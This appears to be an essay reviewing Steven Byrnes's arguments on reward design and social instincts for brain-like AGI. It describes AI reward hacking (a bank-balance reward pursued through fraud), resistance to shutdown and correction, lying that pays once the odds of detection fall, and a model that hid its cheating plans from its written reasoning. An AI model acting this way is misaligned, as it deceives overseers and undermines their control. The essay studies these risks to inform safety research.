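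### Hawkins's argument that a cortex is safe

Jeff Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that leaving out human instincts might itself make machines safe. He divides the brain into a neocortex, which learns a model of the world, and an "old brain", which supplies fear, aggression and the urges to survive and reproduce. He compares the model to a map, as Clay did with Monty, because a map has no goals of its own. In his view, a machine built like a neocortex would have no desire to dominate people or to resist being switched off unless its designers deliberately gave it one.

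Hawkins also accepts that machines doing practical work need goals. He imagines construction robots on Mars, which would be useless if they sat idle all day.

Byrnes agrees in his reply that a cortex by itself might be harmless, but points out that nobody plans to build one that way. A machine that gets things done needs some steering part, and whether the machine is safe depends on what that part rewards. Hawkins's argument works fairly well for something like Monty with a person choosing every goal, but not for robots that have to run a building site for a year.

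A machine can also come to protect itself without a survival instinct. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Staying switched on helps with almost any long-term goal, as do money and influence, so machines with very different goals would tend to seek them. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Byrnes thinks it is avoidable in principle, because it comes from caring about how the world turns out, and a system can also care about how it is behaving now. But an AGI that didn't care about future results would achieve little, and he expects companies that built one to lose to competitors whose AGI did care.

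Byrnes also finds Hawkins's view inconsistent. Hawkins identifies people's true selves with the neocortex and hopes they will overcome the old brain's primitive urges. Byrnes objects that if the neocortex has no goals, it can't hope for anything, so the wish for a better future has to come from the same regions as hunger.

Byrnes supports this claim in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. If programmers set MuZero's reward to zero for every outcome, he says, it will make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This example shows only that reinforcement learning needs a reward. Better evidence comes from the rodent hypothalamus, where researchers have found small groups of cells for parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. This suggests that kindness, like violence, is not a product of the neocortex. If so, an engineer who leaves out the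 whole old brain to get rid of aggression also leaves out the source of kindness.

### The bank-balance drive

Suppose a company wants an AGI that makes money, so its engineers reward the system for every increase in the company's bank balance. Byrnes predicts that this invented drive would work for a while and then fail catastrophically.

Rewarding the system for its bank balance would work at first because a weak system has few options. If it can only write advertisements and adjust prices, its best option is to sell more products, which might earn £40,000 a month. Once it can negotiate with banks, it can borrow £2 million, which raises the balance fifty times as much. The engineers might respond by subtracting debts from the reward. Borrowing would then no longer raise the reward, but fraud still would, and so would breaking into the bank's website. The reward doesn't distinguish honest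 income from theft, though it would seem to while the system was too weak to steal.

Each correction blocks a route that somebody has thought of. A more capable system finds others, and some of them may do irreversible harm before anyone can react. The drive also gives the AGI a reason to stop people from correcting it, because if engineers replace the reward it currently cares about, it will do worse by that reward.

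Today's language models provide some evidence on the other side. If a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make sure a file doesn't waste memory, it will normally fix the program, although deleting the file's contents would also meet the request. Byrnes acknowledges this but attributes it mostly to imitation, because the model learned from text by people who would have fixed the program. He doesn't expect such common sense in a system that gets its abilities mainly from pursuing rewards. Future models should help test this prediction, since developers keep adding reinforcement learning to systems that began by imitating people.

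*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) predicts that, unless somebody invents new techniques, superintelligent machines will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits them, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. This is roughly what one would expect from an AGI with the needed drives, a few invented ones and no social instincts.

### The case for social instincts

Byrnes holds that social instincts give people the desire to behave ethically. He imagines someone insisting that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. When you ask why, they say that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should. No such answer will move you unless it connects to something you already care about. He thinks moral arguments work the same way, and that they eventually connect to an innate drive, such as sympathy or a sense of fairness.

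His example is again sociopaths, who can answer questions about what is honourable or just but aren't motivated by the answers. He mentions an empathy course for psychopaths that apparently only made them better at faking empathy. An AGI with no social instincts could likewise pass any ethics exam and be honest when honesty benefited it, but have no reason to be honest otherwise.

A Kantian would deny this, holding that recognizing an action as wrong can motivate a fully rational being, whatever its instincts. Byrnes follows Hume, who argued that facts alone can't tell anyone what they ought to do. It is safer for an engineer to assume that Hume is right. Adding sympathy may be unnecessary if the Kantians are right, but if Hume is right, nothing else will motivate an AI built without it to act morally.

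*Two paths forward* describes two ways to build an AGI that treats people well. In a "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should want, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and use rewards and other tools to make it want that. In a "social-instinct AGI", the designers install edited versions of the drives that lead people to behave well, and let the system develop its own goals. They may not know what those goals will be, so their confidence in the system comes from understanding how the drives produce goals.

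Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic that the second kind is possible, because humans are working examples of it, while nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. He wants researchers to pursue both, and suggests that an AGI with a fixed task could have social instincts as a safeguard against unexpected behaviour.

Human social instincts are not entirely reassuring as a model, since people with ordinary ones have owned slaves and started wars. Among brilliant people, Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who by his account was good all round, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and whom he clearly despises. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people, and wouldn't extrapolate one to a machine with ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain.

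Designers can't predict an AGI's behaviour just by looking at people, because it will have a different childhood, a different body or none, and an incomplete copy of human drives. They would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to form a conscience, and nobody has one. Competition makes the problem worse, because companies might find that ruthless, selfish AGIs earn more than generous ones.

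Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has suggested copying the maternal instinct, which gives a baby a lot of control over a much more capable mother. *Asterisk* suggests this idea could become a research programme, perhaps by comparing related species with different social instincts, but warns that methods for steering a brain might not work on a superintelligence. A mother also overrules her child when she thinks she knows better, and people might not want an AGI to treat them that way.

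### Why kind parents are not enough

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that if human children learn to be good from loving families, an AGI might too. The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pulls off the lever that controls this power and takes it to his own ship, where it works. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

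People notice the effect of upbringing, as they notice the lever, because upbringing varies from family to family, but overlook the brain machinery that responds to it because nearly every child has it. Yudkowsky adds that a response to the environment needs more machinery than a fixed trait. An animal that always grows thick fur needs only the genes for fur, while one that grows it only in cold weather also needs a way to detect cold and a connection from that detector to its fur. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only if people raise it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind regardless.

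Byrnes also argues that children don't simply copy what surrounds them. Children who hear a mixture of languages without consistent grammar will develop a language with consistent grammar, called a creole. He also notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in human homes, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result.

Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that programmers would have to write any human-like emotional response line by line. Language models have learned from human text to respond to kindness and hostility in recognisably human ways, without anyone writing those responses by hand. His main point still holds, because an AI must have the machinery for such responses before its upbringing can have any effect.

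Byrnes accepts that upbringing would matter for an AGI that already had social instincts. People from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting damage. But he thinks the effects of a good upbringing would fade if it didn't suit the AGI's drives, because the AGI would keep learning. Similarly, children often adopt their parents' habits while living at home and drop them as adults in a distant city. An early lesson might have a more lasting effect if the AGI took an irreversible action or edited its own code before it changed its mind.

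Raising an AGI in a family could also be impractically slow. Byrnes estimates that a simulated brain might run about 1,000 times as fast as a real one, and so could go through 20 years of experience in a week. If its training included 5,000 hours of conversation with people at human speed, the conversation alone would take about 30 weeks. Companies that skipped it would be far ahead. He suggests instead showing the AGI sped-up videos of people, with labels for the characters it ought to admire. This might work, but whoever wrote the labels would have enormous influence over its values.

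### The danger of copying only part

Since nobody is likely to copy human social instincts completely, it matters what a partial copy would do. Suppose that designers manage to copy only sympathy. Byrnes's description of how it works can be written, in simplified form, as

R = p × f × a × w

R is the reward from thinking about somebody. p is 1 if the system thinks of them as a person and 0 if it doesn't. f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is how important they seem, and w is how well they seem to be doing, with negative values for suffering.

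Take a friend in distress, with f = 1, a = 0.5 and w = −0.8. The reward is −0.4, which feels bad, and the intended response is to help. Say that helping costs effort worth 0.2 and brings w up to 0. But the system has other ways to feel better:

| Response | What changes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | −0.40 |
| Help | w rises to 0, at a cost of 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Decide that the friend doesn't matter much | a falls to 0.1 | −0.08 |
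| Think about something else | The circuit stops responding | 0 |
| Stop seeing the friend as a person | p falls to 0 | 0 |
| Believe that the friend is fine | w seems to be 0 | 0 |
| Decide that the friend is an enemy | f falls to −1 | 0.40 |

With these made-up numbers, helping is worse than every other response except doing nothing. Byrnes thinks people do look away, dehumanise others and invent reasons why someone deserves to suffer, partly because sympathy is unpleasant. They don't always do this, and one reason he gives is the approval reward. If being visibly compassionate were worth another 0.3, helping would total 0.1 and beat looking away. An AGI with sympathy but no wish for approval would lack that reason to help. Removing the enemy setting would rule out only the last row of the table.

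Sympathy alone can also lead to too much interference. A system whose only goal was to raise w might secretly drug unhappy people or put them in a pleasant simulation against their will. In people, Byrnes says, the approval reward usually prevents this. Sympathy also makes a system easier to manipulate, since anyone who can fake distress can influence what it does.

Social instincts also depend on detecting who counts as a person, and humans can get this wrong, feeling sympathy for teddy bears but not for slaves. An AGI might make stranger mistakes. Byrnes worries that it could feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans. If it also had a drive for approval, it might care mainly about what other AIs thought of it.

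The strength of each drive also matters. Byrnes believes that people with a drive at either extreme of the human range tend to have serious psychological problems, and that designers could find a good middle setting only by trial and error. But a setting that works in a test may not work elsewhere. A partial copy of human instincts could therefore be worse than a simpler machine with a narrow task and close supervision. Byrnes would still prefer the partial copy to an AGI that didn't care about people at all.

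### Designing reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complains that researchers spend too little time on what to reward. He says a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook might give the subject a few paragraphs and devote the rest to how to get more reward. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where people who study the brain for ideas about AI concentrate on learning and mostly ignore the hypothalamus. One reader replied that language-model developers face the same problem. The reader argued that pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave and reinforcement learning selects among them, yet few people study how a different reward would change the result.

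A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, criticises nearly all proposals for using what Byrnes calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on a system's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Suppose an AGI gains 1 point from a lie and loses 5 if somebody notices. The expected reward is 1 − 5p, where p is the chance of getting caught. At p = 0.5, that is −1.5. If the AGI becomes a better liar and p falls to 0.05, the expected reward rises to 0.75, so the AGI is rewarded on average for lying despite the penalty.

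Many people dislike lying even when nobody will ever find out. Byrnes attributes this to innate brain circuits that respond to thoughts as well as events. He gives the example of a button that would destroy a forever unreachable planet of happy aliens and give his wife a cup of bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. If such a thought took 2 points from the AGI every time it lied, the skilful lie would be worth −1.25.

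Byrnes explains why people don't learn that absent victims can't hurt them. The predictor that recognises other people keeps responding to thoughts of them, but it learns only when innate detectors for faces, voices or touch confirm that somebody is there, so a person doesn't unlearn compassion when other people leave. He gives a similar explanation for why idle thoughts of cake don't weaken its link to sweetness.

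Rewarding a system for its thoughts can fail to change its behaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote the plan down. People can similarly avoid feeling sympathy for a victim by no longer thinking of the victim as a person. A perfect copy of human compassion would have the same weakness, because evolution has not fully solved this problem.

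Other researchers hope to make an AGI safe without giving it any human instinct. A reader's comment on *Reward Function Design*, drawing on work by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an AI that values wealth w according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how strongly it avoids risk. However rich it gets, u never reaches 1. Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability q and leave the AI with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth less than q, even if success would bring it the whole world. A guaranteed payment of m is worth more than that whenever m is at least −ln(1 − q)/α. With α = 0.01 per dollar and an even chance of success, about $69 is enough, and a 99% chance raises the price only to about $461.

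The commenter thinks this design makes cheating on the reward impossible. That seems too strong, because the AI could still get its reward by fooling whoever checks the work, and training might give it a different attitude to risk than its designers intended. But the calculation shows that an invented drive doesn't have to resemble the bank-balance drive, whose value rises without limit as the system takes more.
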